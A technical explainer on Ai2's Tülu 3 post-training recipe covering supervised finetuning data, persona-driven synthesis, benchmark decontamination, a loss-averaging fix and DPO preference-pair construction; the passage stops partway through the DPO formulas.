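# Tülu 3: The Post-Training Recipe and How Its Data Were Made

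## What Tülu 3 is and what was released

Tülu 3 is a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, released in November 2024 along with the data, code and instructions for making them. Ai2 started from Llama 3.1, a set of models that Meta trained on raw text and published. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe how to turn those models into assistants, in enough detail for an outside group to repeat the work. The models come in three sizes, 8B, 70B and 405B, named for their billions of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model).

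### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the line "What is the capital of Kenya?", it may well continue with "Nairobi", but it may also continue with "What is the capital of Uganda?", because lists of quiz questions look like that. The model contains the knowledge needed to answer, but it wasn't trained specifically to do so. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, and Tülu 3 does it in three stages.

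The first stage is supervised finetuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses to prompts. The model learns to answer questions and keep to a chat format, but it also picks up the habits of whoever wrote the examples, including bad ones. No responses are labeled as poor at this stage.

Preference tuning supplies that contrast by training on preference pairs, each with one prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. This helps with qualities that are easier to recognise than to demonstrate, such as completeness or tone. Tülu 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without needing a separate model to score responses.

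The last training stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and only correct attempts receive a reward. Training then makes rewarded behaviour more likely. RLVR works only where a program can check the answer, so Tülu 3 used it for mathematics problems and instructions with a testable condition, such as a word limit.

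### Why Ai2 built it

OpenAI published an influential early recipe of this kind, for InstructGPT, in 2022. Post-training then grew longer and more complicated, while laboratories wrote less about it. Ai2 complains on the project page that most successful models came with limited information about their post-training data, code or recipe. On 20 November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that no developer of a top-50 model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released the model's post-training data.

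Two open recipes from late 2023, Ai2's Tülu 2 and Hugging Face's Zephyr, had shown that DPO worked on a modest budget. A year later, open groups were still using much the same ingredients, and their models lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions. In a launch essay, Interconnects' *Tülu 3*, first author Nathan Lambert attributed this to a shortage of knowledge and resources. Open groups relied mostly on one preference dataset, UltraFeedback, with about 60,000 samples, while Meta had around 200 people working on post-training. Lambert was promoting a release, so his account of a slump that Tülu 3 ends deserves some caution. Still, the difference in scale seems real enough, since Ai2 went on to build preference sets of more than 300,000 prompts.

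Tülu 3's target was Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models. They were a good choice because Meta built them from the same base models. A difference in scores between Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct at the same size therefore comes from post-training, whereas a difference from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 could also come from the base model.

### Skills and benchmarks

Lambert and colleagues first named the skills they wanted: knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following, chat, and safety. They chose benchmarks (standard tests) for each, identified where existing open recipes fell short, and collected or generated data for those weak spots. They used a development suite of benchmarks to guide decisions during the project and held back a separate unseen suite until the end to check whether the gains carried over to tests that had not influenced the work.

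| Skill | Benchmark | What it contains | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | Development |
| | PopQA | Short factual questions, many on obscure topics | Development |
| | TruthfulQA | Questions that invite popular misconceptions | Development |
| | MMLU-Pro | A harder MMLU with more answer options | Unseen |
| | GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | Unseen |
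| Reasoning | BigBenchHard | Multi-step puzzles in logic and language | Development |
| | DROP | Passages with questions that need counting or arithmetic | Development |
| | AGIEval English | Questions from admission and professional exams | Unseen |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | Development |
| | MATH | Competition problems | Development |
| | DeepMind Mathematics | Computer-generated school exercises | Unseen |
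| Coding | HumanEval | Short Python functions, checked by running tests | Development |
| | HumanEval+ | The same problems with many more tests | Development |
| | BigCodeBench | Tasks that call real software libraries | Unseen |
| Instruction following and chat | IFEval | Instructions that a program can check | Development |
| | AlpacaEval 2 | Open requests; an LLM judge compares the response with GPT-4 Turbo's | Development |
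| | IFEval-OOD | Checkable instructions of kinds absent from IFEval | Unseen |
| | HREF | Everyday instructions, with human-written responses as a reference | Unseen |
| Safety | Average of six tests | Refusing harmful requests, some in disguise, without refusing harmless ones | Development |

An LLM judge, as in the AlpacaEval row, is a language model that rates other models' responses.

On HumanEval and HumanEval+, the model gets ten attempts at each problem and needs only one success, so its scores are higher than the usual single-attempt scores. The headline average for the 8B and 70B models is a plain mean of the twelve development scores in the model card, Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B*. The three knowledge tests therefore make up a quarter of the average, safety a twelfth, and coding a sixth, even though the two coding tests use the same set of problems. A team that tunes its data against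 such an average is also tuning against those weights.

Working from benchmarks also leaves some abilities out. The models work primarily in English, and Lambert and colleagues leave long documents, extended conversations, other languages and tool use to future work.

### What is in the release

Ai2 published a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's weights) after every stage, while most projects publish only the last one. A researcher can therefore take the model after SFT, try a different kind of preference tuning, and compare the result with Ai2's without repeating SFT. The table lists the checkpoint names for the 8B model, and names for the other sizes follow the same pattern.

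| Stage | 8B checkpoint | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3.1-8B (from Meta) | Undisclosed |
| SFT | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT | tulu-3-sft-mixture: 939,344 prompts with responses |
| DPO | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | llama-3.1-tulu-3-8b-preference-mixture |
| RLVR, the final model | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B | RLVR-GSM-MATH-IF-Mixed-Constraints |
| Reward model | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RM | Preference pairs |

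The finished model is the one with no suffix in its name. It is easy to confuse with earlier checkpoints. For example, the European Open Source AI Index, an independent register, names the final 405B model but links to the DPO checkpoint. The last training stage, RLVR, relies on a program to check answers. The reward model provides the starting weights for a helper model that estimates, during RLVR, how much reward a half-written response will go on to earn. All three model sizes use the same 8B reward model.

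All model sizes use the same SFT data, but the preference data differ by size. Ai2's Hugging Face collection, *tulu 3 datasets*, has one preference mixture for the 8B SFT checkpoint and another for the 70B one, because some of the responses come from the model being trained. Using the 8B mixture to reproduce the 70B model would therefore be a slightly different experiment. The rest of the collection consists of the individual datasets Ai2 created, which are useful for groups that want only the mathematics or instruction-following data.

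The code is in two repositories. Open-instruct holds the training code for all three stages and the decontamination tool, which finds training data that overlap with test questions. OLMES runs the benchmarks. Open-instruct also has some evaluation code, but Ai2 no longer maintains it, and the repository's guide, *Welcome to Open Instruct*, points users to OLMES.

The Tülu 3 models have had limited safety training and, unlike ChatGPT, come without a filter on their responses. Ai2 warns in the model card that they can produce problematic outputs, especially when a user asks for them.

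### What the training cost

Lambert and colleagues report how many GPUs (the processors that do the training) each final run used and how many hours it took. Multiplying the two numbers gives GPU-hours.

| Stage | 8B | GPU-hours | 70B | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 32 GPUs for 6 hours | 192 | 64 GPUs for 50 hours | 3,200 |
| DPO | 8 GPUs for 10 hours | 80 | 64 GPUs for 19 hours | 1,216 |
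| RLVR | 8 GPUs for 65 hours | 520 | 48 GPUs for 60 hours | 2,880 |
| Total | 81 hours | 792 | 129 hours | 7,296 |

At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, running the recipe costs about $2,000 for the 8B model and about $18,000 for the 70B. A university group could afford the first and perhaps the second. These figures exclude the cost of developing the recipe, including ablations (runs that remove or change one ingredient to measure its effect) and failed attempts, as well as the fees for generating data with commercial models.

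DPO uses the least compute of any stage at both model sizes. RLVR takes about two thirds of the 8B total, far more than SFT, even though it uses many fewer prompts. This is because the model has to generate responses before it can train on them.

Ai2's *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) reports that RLVR on the 405B model took 256 GPUs, with 16 generating responses and 240 training. Each round of generating responses, training and copying the new weights to the generation GPUs lasted about 35 minutes. The team had meant to train for longer but ran out of compute, and the high compute requirements limited how much it could tune the settings.

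### How open is it?

Ai2 calls the recipe fully open. This is close to right for post-training, since anyone can download the weights, the prompts and responses, and the code, but it is not true of the models as a whole. Assessors for the European Open Source AI Index's *Tülu* entry, in a version from March 2026, found the finetuning code well documented and the data sources set out in the paper, but reported that nothing was known about the data behind Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. If a Tülu 3 model gets a test question right, researchers can use Ai2's files to check whether the question was in the post-training data, but not whether it was in Meta's training data.

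All the checkpoints carry Meta's Llama 3.1 Community License, which the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the usual definition of open source, has not approved. The licence requires anyone who distributes a model derived from Llama to start its name with "Llama", which is why the file names are long. It also requires the largest technology companies to get separate permission from Meta. Ai2 says the models are intended for research and educational use. It adds that Google's terms for Gemma and Alibaba's licence for Qwen also apply, because the training data include output from third-party models.

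The data depend on closed models too. GPT-4o wrote many of the new prompts and responses and rated responses for the preference pairs, and Claude wrote some of the responses. Ai2's model card mentions Google's and Alibaba's terms but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Yet Lambert remarks in the launch essay that closed laboratories train on their own models' responses partly for legal reasons, since OpenAI's terms of service prohibit them from distilling GPT-4 (training on its output). A nonprofit that publishes research may see little risk here, but a company that wants to sell a model trained on the Tülu 3 data should ask a lawyer first.

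The collection page lists no single licence for the data, and the SFT mixture draws on many public datasets that have their own terms. Lambert and colleagues considered licences and provenance when they chose those datasets. They left out ShareGPT, a popular collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, because its legal status was doubtful.

An outside group can retrain Tülu 3 from the published files without needing anything from OpenAI or Anthropic. Regenerating the synthetic data is harder because it requires paid access to those companies' models, in versions they may have since withdrawn.

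### Later releases

The 8B and 70B models came out on 22 November 2024, according to the log in the open-instruct guide, and the 405B model followed on 30 January 2025. On 12 February 2025, Ai2 released Tülu 3.1, only at 8B. For this version, Ai2 repeated the last training stage with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that doesn't use the helper model. Tülu 3.1 beat the original 8B model on almost all of Ai2's evaluations. The paper later appeared at COLM, a conference on language modelling.

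Ai2 also applied the recipe to its own base models, beginning with OLMo 2, which removed the dependence on Meta. *Olmo 3*, released on 20 November 2025, lets users trace a model back through post-training to the text its base model was trained on. Ai2 also began using much more compute for reinforcement learning. For Olmo 3.1, an update released on 12 December 2025, it continued one reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs. Those 21 days took about 113,000 GPU-hours, 39 times what RLVR took for Tülu 3 70B.

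On 1 December 2026, Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* presented the newest model with the Tulu name, a 4B agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds. The model is specialized for this task and does not replace the general recipe. A day earlier, Ai2 published Olmicro, five small base models for studying how abilities develop during training.

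## Collecting prompts and building the supervised finetuning mixture

To build the SFT mixture, Ai2 selected public datasets, generated prompts for skills they covered poorly, removed overlap with the benchmarks, chose a response for each prompt, and adjusted how much of each dataset to include.

### Choosing public datasets

Lambert and colleagues surveyed the available datasets and reviewed each one by hand. For variety, they included WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with ChatGPT; OpenAssistant, written by volunteers; No Robots, written by expert annotators; and FLAN v2, a large compilation of older language-processing tasks. They chose others for particular skills, such as OpenMathInstruct 2 and NuminaMath-TIR for mathematics, Evol CodeAlpaca for coding, and Aya for languages other than English. They left out datasets that did not improve results in early experiments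 or had restrictive licences.

Checking provenance took more work, because many public datasets are compiled from other datasets, and a clear licence on the whole may not cover every part. ShareGPT was the main problem, because users had not agreed to have their conversations released as a dataset or used in training. Ai2 used WildChat instead of ShareGPT. It also removed the ShareGPT portion of UltraFeedback and rejected HelpSteer2, which used ShareGPT prompts.

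The pool contained 23.3 million prompts, including Ai2's own synthetic ones. OpenMathInstruct 2 supplied 22.0 million of them, but the final mixture uses only 50,000 of those. All the other sources together supplied about 1.4 million.

### Writing prompts with personas

A language model asked to write 100,000 mathematics problems tends to repeat the same few. Persona-driven synthesis counters this by asking the model to write each prompt as a particular person would. Ai2 took about 250,000 personas from Persona Hub, a public collection of short descriptions such as "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks", and inserted them into templates for GPT-4o.

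Suppose the persona is a beekeeper who weighs each hive through the winter. The template for hard mathematics opens with "Create a math problem related to the following persona" and then gives the description. Under the template's notes, the problem must be specific to this person, be solvable only by "top talents", and come without a solution. GPT-4o might write that a hive weighs 45 kg at the start of winter and that after *t* days the bees are eating honey at a rate of 0.1 + 0.002*t* kg a day, then ask when the hive will weigh 25 kg. Ai2 then uses another template to have GPT-4o solve the problem step by step and end with a fixed sentence stating the final answer. In *T* days the bees eat 0.1*T* + 0.001*T*² kg, which equals the required 20 kg when *T* is 100.

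That sentence follows one of the three answer formats that Ai2's scoring program for MATH recognises. A model trained on these solutions therefore learns to put its answer where the program can find it, in addition to whatever mathematics it learns. Accepting three formats instead of one raised some reported MATH scores by up to 10 points.

The coding template would have the same beekeeper post a Python question on Stack Overflow, perhaps about a function that finds hives losing weight too quickly. GPT-4o wrote these questions too, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the programs that answer them. For instruction following, Ai2 wrote 33 example instructions by hand and gave GPT-4o one of them along with each persona. The beekeeper might ask for exactly three paragraphs of advice on feeding bees. The examples cover 25 types of constraint, all from IFEval.

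The result was 219,940 mathematics problems, 34,999 coding problems and 29,980 instructions with constraints, for a total of 284,919. Lambert and colleagues mention no check that GPT-4o's solutions were correct when they describe these steps. Some of the solutions are probably wrong, since the template calls for very hard problems.

For safety, Ai2 drew on its own earlier datasets of plain and disguised harmful requests. It added harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, which helped keep the model from refusing too often.

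### Removing test questions from the data

Decontamination compares each training prompt with each benchmark question by looking for shared 8-grams, which are runs of eight consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words). A prompt and a question match if more than 50% of the question's tokens lie in 8-grams that also occur in the prompt.

Suppose a test question has 40 tokens, so a match needs at least 21 covered tokens. A training prompt shares one run of 15 tokens with it and another of 9. Both runs contain an 8-gram, so 24 tokens (60%) are covered and the two match. If the shorter run had only 7 tokens, it would not count, so coverage would drop to 15 tokens (37.5%) and the two would not match.

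Ai2 flagged a dataset when its prompts matched more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark. HumanEval has 164 problems, so four matches were enough. Evol CodeAlpaca matched 116 of them (70.7%), so a high HumanEval score from a model trained on the original dataset would largely have measured memorization.

The table gives the largest overlap for each flagged dataset that Ai2 cleaned and kept. Do-Anything-Now and WildGuardTest are two of the six safety tests.

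| Dataset | Benchmark | Share of benchmark matched | Share of dataset removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 70.7% | 3.5% |
| WildChat, GPT-4 part | Do-Anything-Now | 54.0% | 5.4% |
| WildGuardMix | Do-Anything-Now | 39.7% | 1.1% |
| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH | 18.2% | 11.3% |
| WildJailbreak | WildGuardTest | 8.2% | 0.7% |

Removing 3.5% of Evol CodeAlpaca was enough to decontaminate it, so a dataset can be badly contaminated even when nearly all of its items are clean. ShareGPT would also have needed decontamination, because it matched 19.2% of AlpacaEval. Lambert and colleagues warn that records of real chatbot use are especially likely to contain benchmark questions, presumably because people paste them in to test the chatbot.

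If a dataset overlapped with an unseen benchmark, Ai2 dropped the whole dataset. If a dataset overlapped with a development benchmark, Ai2 dropped it only when the model did about as well without it, and otherwise removed just the matching items. Average scores fell slightly after these rounds of cleaning, as one would expect.

The method catches mathematics problems in which only the numbers have changed, but misses paraphrases. Ai2 also tried using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) to compare prompts by meaning, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a different question on the same topic. The mixture could therefore still contain a benchmark question that GPT-4o had reworded.

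### Choosing the responses

Ai2 generally kept an existing response if a person or a leading model had written it. It used only the GPT-4 conversations from WildChat. If a prompt had no response, or only one from a weaker model, Ai2 usually had GPT-4o write a new one. The team discarded empty responses and any that contained information about a model or its developer, since a model trained on "I was made by OpenAI" may repeat it.

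This approach assumes that the strongest available writer produces the best response to train on. In *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025) instead collected several responses to each prompt and kept the one to which the base model assigned the highest probability, on the theory that familiar text disturbs the model's existing knowledge less. They did this for 350,400 prompts from the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 data and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the selected responses.

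| Response used for each of the 350,400 prompts | Average score |
|---|---|
| The one in the SFT mixture | 30.5 |
| A random candidate | 32.8 |
| The candidate the base model found most probable | 35.9 |

The candidates include winning responses from the preference data, so choosing among them at random already gains 2.3 points over the SFT mixture. The selection rule adds another 3.1. Ai2's SFT checkpoint scored 32.4 after training on the full mixture for twice as many epochs (passes through the data), though one of its scores comes from a different prompt setup. However, the rule can't be taken to its extreme. In a related experiment on reasoning problems, Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on responses from a finetuned copy of itself, and the model's average score fell from 36.8 to 29.4. It seems that responses should be familiar to the model but still contain something it can learn.

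### Assembling the mixture

Ai2 started from a Llama 3.1 model trained on the older Tülu 2 mixture and identified the skills where it lagged. For each skill, the team built the mixture that scored best on that skill alone. They used the scores of these specialised models as an approximate upper limit for a general model. Ai2 then merged the specialised mixtures and revised the result by adding and dropping datasets, decontaminating the data, and cutting down the largest sources.

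| Skill | Items | Share | Of which persona-driven | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 35.6% | 219,940 | NuminaMath-TIR, OpenMathInstruct 2 |
| Coding | 142,275 | 15.1% | 34,999 | Evol CodeAlpaca |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12.4% | None | WildChat, No Robots, OpenAssistant, 24 fixed prompts repeated ten times |
| Safety | 110,983 | 11.8% | None | WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix, CoCoNot |
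| Knowledge | 104,982 | 11.2% | None | FLAN v2, SciRIFF, TableGPT |
| Other languages | 100,000 | 10.6% | None | Aya |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3.2% | 29,980 | None |
| Total | 939,344 | 100% | 284,919 (30%) | |

Replacing the Tülu 2 mixture with the new one raised the average score after SFT from 48.3 to 60.1 at 8B and from 63.6 to 72.6 at 70B. (Other tables in the paper give the 8B checkpoint 60.6, mainly because they use a different prompt for MMLU.) The best competing mixture in Ai2's 8B comparison, from another open project, RLHFlow, averaged 56.0. Tülu 3's lead comes entirely from safety, where it scores 93.1 and RLHFlow scores 43.5. On the other eleven benchmarks, Tülu 3 averages 57.1 and RLHFlow 57.2.

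### What each part contributes

Lambert and colleagues ran four ablations on the 8B model, each leaving out one part of the mixture. The average excludes IFEval-OOD and DeepMind Mathematics, which belong to the unseen suite.

| Benchmark | Full mixture | No WildChat | No safety data | No persona data | No mathematics data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60.1 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 64.1 |
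| MATH | 31.5 | 31.8 | 32.6 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 | 31.2 | 32.6 | 31.8 | 23.3 |
| HumanEval | 86.2 | 85.3 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 86.0 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 70.1 | 71.0 | 53.6 | 70.6 |
| IFEval-OOD | 17.6 | 20.8 | 17.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 12.4 | 13.5 | 12.0 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 95.2 | 74.7 | 93.9 | 93.5 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Ai2 trained the full 8B mixture with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the data, and the averages ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. The drops in the average, from 1.2 to 2.1 points, are much larger than that 0.3-point spread. But the published checkpoint is the best of the five, which gives the full mixture a slight advantage if each ablation had only one run. Scores on single benchmarks usually vary more than averages do, so a difference of a point or less on one benchmark means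 little. At 70B, three seeds gave averages from 70.0 to 72.6. That spread is larger than any of the drops in the average at 8B, so Ai2 could not have reliably detected drops of that size by comparing a single pair of 70B runs.

Without the mathematics data, the model loses 12.1 points on GSM8K and 8.0 on MATH. It also loses 9.0 points on DeepMind Mathematics, so the benefit extends to a benchmark Ai2 had not used for its decisions. The safety data improve safety with little loss in other skills. WildChat mainly helps on AlpacaEval 2.

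Removing the persona data cuts IFEval by 19.2 points but leaves IFEval-OOD about the same, even though both benchmarks test the same skill with different constraints. The persona instructions use IFEval's own 25 constraint types, so the model seems to have learned those constraints rather than the general skill of following precise instructions. The entire fall in the average score comes from IFEval, since the model averages 58.9 on the other eleven benchmarks with the persona data and 59.0 without them.

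The paper says that the GSM8K score falls when the persona data are removed, but its table shows a small rise, from 76.2 to 76.8. The MATH score does fall, but only by 1.4 points, even though the persona data contain 219,940 problems, nearly a quarter of the mixture. These problems might help more than this suggests, because the public mathematics data stayed in and may have made up for their absence. To test this, Ai2 would have needed to remove only the public mathematics data.

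### Other ways of selecting the data

Ai2 spent months adjusting its mixture, but random selection from the same source datasets scored slightly higher on average across seven tasks in a later study. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, used various methods to select 939,000 items from the full-size datasets behind Tülu 3, then trained Llama 3.1 8B with Ai2's settings. Random selection averaged 74.6, or 74.7 when it drew equally from each source, compared with 73.3 for the official SFT checkpoint.

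That result counts against hand curation, but the seven tasks leave out safety, IFEval and MATH, all of which Ai2 had targeted with special data. Random selection also benefits from the earlier decision about which datasets to consider. The best method in the study, RDS+, averaged 76.1. It picks items whose representations inside the model resemble those of sample questions, which here came from the same seven tasks used for testing. When the samples came from a different benchmark, Arena Hard, the average fell to 67.3. The method works well if a team knows exactly which tasks it wants the model to do well, but it seems risky for a general assistant.

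Another approach is to filter by quality. Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, used Llama 3.3 70B to label every item in the Tülu 3 mixture and in SmolTalk, a dataset of about 1.1 million items. They found that 95% of the Tülu 3 items have one exchange between user and assistant, while 70% of SmolTalk's have several. They then combined the best items from both into a set of 808,000 called TuluTalk.

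Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.3 on 14 benchmarks when trained on Tülu 3, 51.4 with SmolTalk and 51.6 with TuluTalk. Tülu 3 did best on coding, and nearly two thirds of SmolTalk's lead over it comes from TruthfulQA. The averages need some caution, because two unrelated benchmarks, GPQA and MuSR, have identical scores in every column of the results, which looks like a copying error. More usefully, Djuhera and colleagues found in a smaller trial that selecting data on quality alone made the model fall behind on coding and instruction following, and they had to relax the thresholds to bring back some of the lost variety.

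Zhang and colleagues report that Ai2 used the same SFT mixture for OLMo 2 as for Tülu 3, although *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) mentions a focus on permissive data, so the two mixtures may differ in places. For Olmo 3, Ai2 used newer datasets in separate SFT stages, with Dolci Think for the version that reasons at length before answering and Dolci Instruct for the ordinary assistant.

### Training settings

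| Setting | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (size of each update) | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Items per update (batch size) | 128 | 128 | 256 |
| Epochs | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximum length in tokens | 4,096 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Updates in total, approximately | 14,700 | 14,700 | 7,300 |

The learning rate rises over the first 3% of updates and then falls linearly. In tests with the Tülu 2 mixture, training for more than two epochs did not improve results further. The average score kept rising with more data, up to the full mixture, though the TruthfulQA score fell. Ai2 stopped there to save its remaining prompts for preference tuning.

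The choice of base model can matter more than changes to the mixture. After finetuning on the same mixture, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4 on MATH and Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5. This 17.9-point gap is more than twice what the Llama model lost when Ai2 removed all the mathematics data.

### The loss-averaging fault

Early in the project, Ai2 noticed a performance gap between models it trained with open-instruct and those it trained in other setups, such as on Google's TPU chips. The cause was largely a fault in how Transformers, a widely used software library, averaged the loss. The loss measures how low a probability the model assigns to the correct tokens, and training adjusts the model to reduce it.

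A full batch often doesn't fit in memory, so the software processes it in pieces and combines the results, a technique called gradient accumulation. Take a batch of two responses with $n_1$ and $n_2$ tokens and total losses $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. If the software processes them together, it computes

$$L_{\text{together}} = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{n_1 + n_2}$$

If it processes them separately and averages the two results, it computes

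$$L_{\text{separate}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\ell_1}{n_1} + \frac{\ell_2}{n_2}\right)$$

Suppose the short response has 10 tokens and a total loss of 20, while the long one has 990 tokens and a total loss of 990. Processing them together weights every token equally and gives an average loss of 1,010 / 1,000 = 1.01. Processing them separately and then averaging the two results gives (2 + 1) / 2 = 1.5. This weights the responses equally, so a token in the short response counts 99 times as much as one in the long response.

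Either weighting could be sensible, but the choice depended on how the software divided the batch, and could also depend on how it divided the work among several GPUs. As a result, two teams could train different models using identical data and settings.

Lambert and colleagues fixed this by summing the losses instead of averaging them, which gives every token equal weight however the software splits the batch. Because a sum is much larger than an average, they had to search for a new learning rate, and 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best. Equal weight per token also means that a long mathematics solution influences the model far more than a one-word answer from FLAN v2, so each source's share of the items in the mixture is only a rough guide to its influence on training. Anyone adapting the recipe can check for the fault by running the same batch whole and in pieces, with random elements switched off.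 The loss and the update should match, apart from rounding.

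## Making preference pairs and training on them

Ai2 made most of its preference pairs by adapting the method behind UltraFeedback, in which several models answer the same prompt and an LLM judge rates the answers. Ai2 used newer models and many more prompts, and added responses from the model it was about to train.

### From a prompt to a pair

Some of the prompts were already in the SFT mixture. Others came from the same public datasets but had not been used. Ai2 made a third group by adding a constraint, such as a word limit, to existing instructions.

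For each prompt, the pipeline picks four models at random from a pool of 22 and collects a response from each. The pool combines strong models, such as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, with weaker ones, so the four responses usually differ in quality. These responses are off-policy, meaning they come from models other than the one being trained. Ai2 also made on-policy pairs, in which Tülu 3's SFT checkpoint wrote one response and an outside model wrote the other.

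GPT-4o then rates each response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty (whether it expresses uncertainty) and truthfulness (whether its facts are right). The pipeline averages the four ratings, uses the response with the highest average as the chosen one, and picks the rejected one at random from those with a lower average.

Suppose the prompt is "Explain in under 100 words why leaves change colour in autumn." The ratings below are invented.

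| Response | Helpfulness | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear, 80 words | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| B: clear, 190 words | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.00 |
| C: vague, one error, 60 words | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3.25 |
| D: mostly wrong, 90 words | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2.75 |

Response A is chosen, and B, C and D are equally likely to be the rejected response. Pairing A with B mainly teaches the model to respect the word limit, while pairing A with D teaches it to get the facts right.

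Averaging has a drawback, though. B exceeded the word limit and still outranks C, which stayed within it. Without A in the sample, B would have become the chosen response, and the pair could have taught the model that word limits don't matter much.

### Pairs for precise instructions

Ai2 avoided this problem in one dataset, Persona IF. It had GPT-4o rewrite each persona-driven instruction with one constraint relaxed. If a beekeeper asks for three paragraphs without commas on feeding bees, the rewritten prompt might ask only for the three paragraphs. An answer to the relaxed prompt will almost certainly contain commas, so Ai2 used it as the rejected response to the original prompt. The chosen and rejected responses can be equally good otherwise, so the main difference between them is the broken constraint.

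Lambert and colleagues found that adding Persona IF improved both the IFEval score and the average score. Similar persona-driven pairs for mathematics and coding didn't improve the benchmarks they targeted, and each set slightly lowered the average, so Ai2 left them out.

For the prompts with added constraints, Ai2 also tried using a program to keep only pairs whose chosen response met the constraint. The IFEval score rose by about a point, but the average score fell slightly, so the final mixtures use the unfiltered pairs. The filter removes mislabeled pairs but also shrinks the dataset, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. The added constraints also follow IFEval's list, so the gain may again be specific to IFEval.

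### The two mixtures

| Source of prompts | 8B pairs | 70B pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT mixture, off-policy responses only | 96,911 | 96,911 |
| SFT mixture, one on-policy response | 19,444 | 19,444 |
| Existing instructions with an added constraint | 65,530 | 65,530 |
| WildChat prompts that contain constraints | 10,792 | 10,792 |
| WildChat prompts used in SFT | 17,207 | 17,207 |
| WildChat prompts not used in SFT | None | 82,783 |
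| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 41,635 | 41,635 |
| Persona IF | 19,890 | None |
| Total | 271,409 | 334,302 |

The 70B mixture adds the unused WildChat prompts and drops Persona IF, and its on-policy responses come from the 70B checkpoint.

### Testing the choices

Ai2 found that adding new prompts improved the results after DPO, but enlarging a dataset by repeating prompts with different pairs of responses brought little benefit. A group with money for more data would therefore do better to spend it on new prompts before extra responses.

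Prompts that the model had not seen during SFT worked slightly better than reused ones, and combining the two worked best. But the 8B mixture takes about half its pairs directly from prompts used in SFT, and it leaves out 82,783 pairs with WildChat prompts that SFT had not used. The advantage of new prompts was evidently too small to determine the choice of prompts on its own.

Including on-policy responses gave a better average score than using only off-policy ones. A plausible reason is that a pair helps more when it contains mistakes the model makes. If the rejected response contains a mistake the SFT checkpoint never makes, the model has little to unlearn.

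To compare judges, Ai2 had five models rate responses to 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, then trained a model on each set of ratings. The trained models' average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4 Turbo were so close to GPT-4o that the order of the top three may be chance. A group that uses only open models could use Llama 3.1 405B as its judge and get almost the same average score.

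Ai2 also kept the prompts of existing preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback, and regenerated the responses and ratings with its own pipeline. Models trained on the regenerated versions were generally better than those trained on the originals. This supports the pipeline as a whole, but it doesn't show which part helped, because both the responding models and the judge had changed.

### The two training objectives

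DPO compares the model in training with a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model, which here is the SFT checkpoint. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_c - \rho_r)\big), \qquad \rho_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one, and $i$ stands for either $c$ or $r$. The model with current weights $\theta$ assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ to the whole response $y$, and the reference model assigns it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the reference. When $\beta$ is large, a small shift is enough to satisfy the objective.

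Each log-ratio, $\rho_c$ or $\rho_r$, measures how much more probable a response has become since training began. Both start at zero, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.693. A different initial loss suggests a mistake, such as loading the wrong reference model.

Length-normalized DPO divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response, $|y_c|$ or $|y_r|$:

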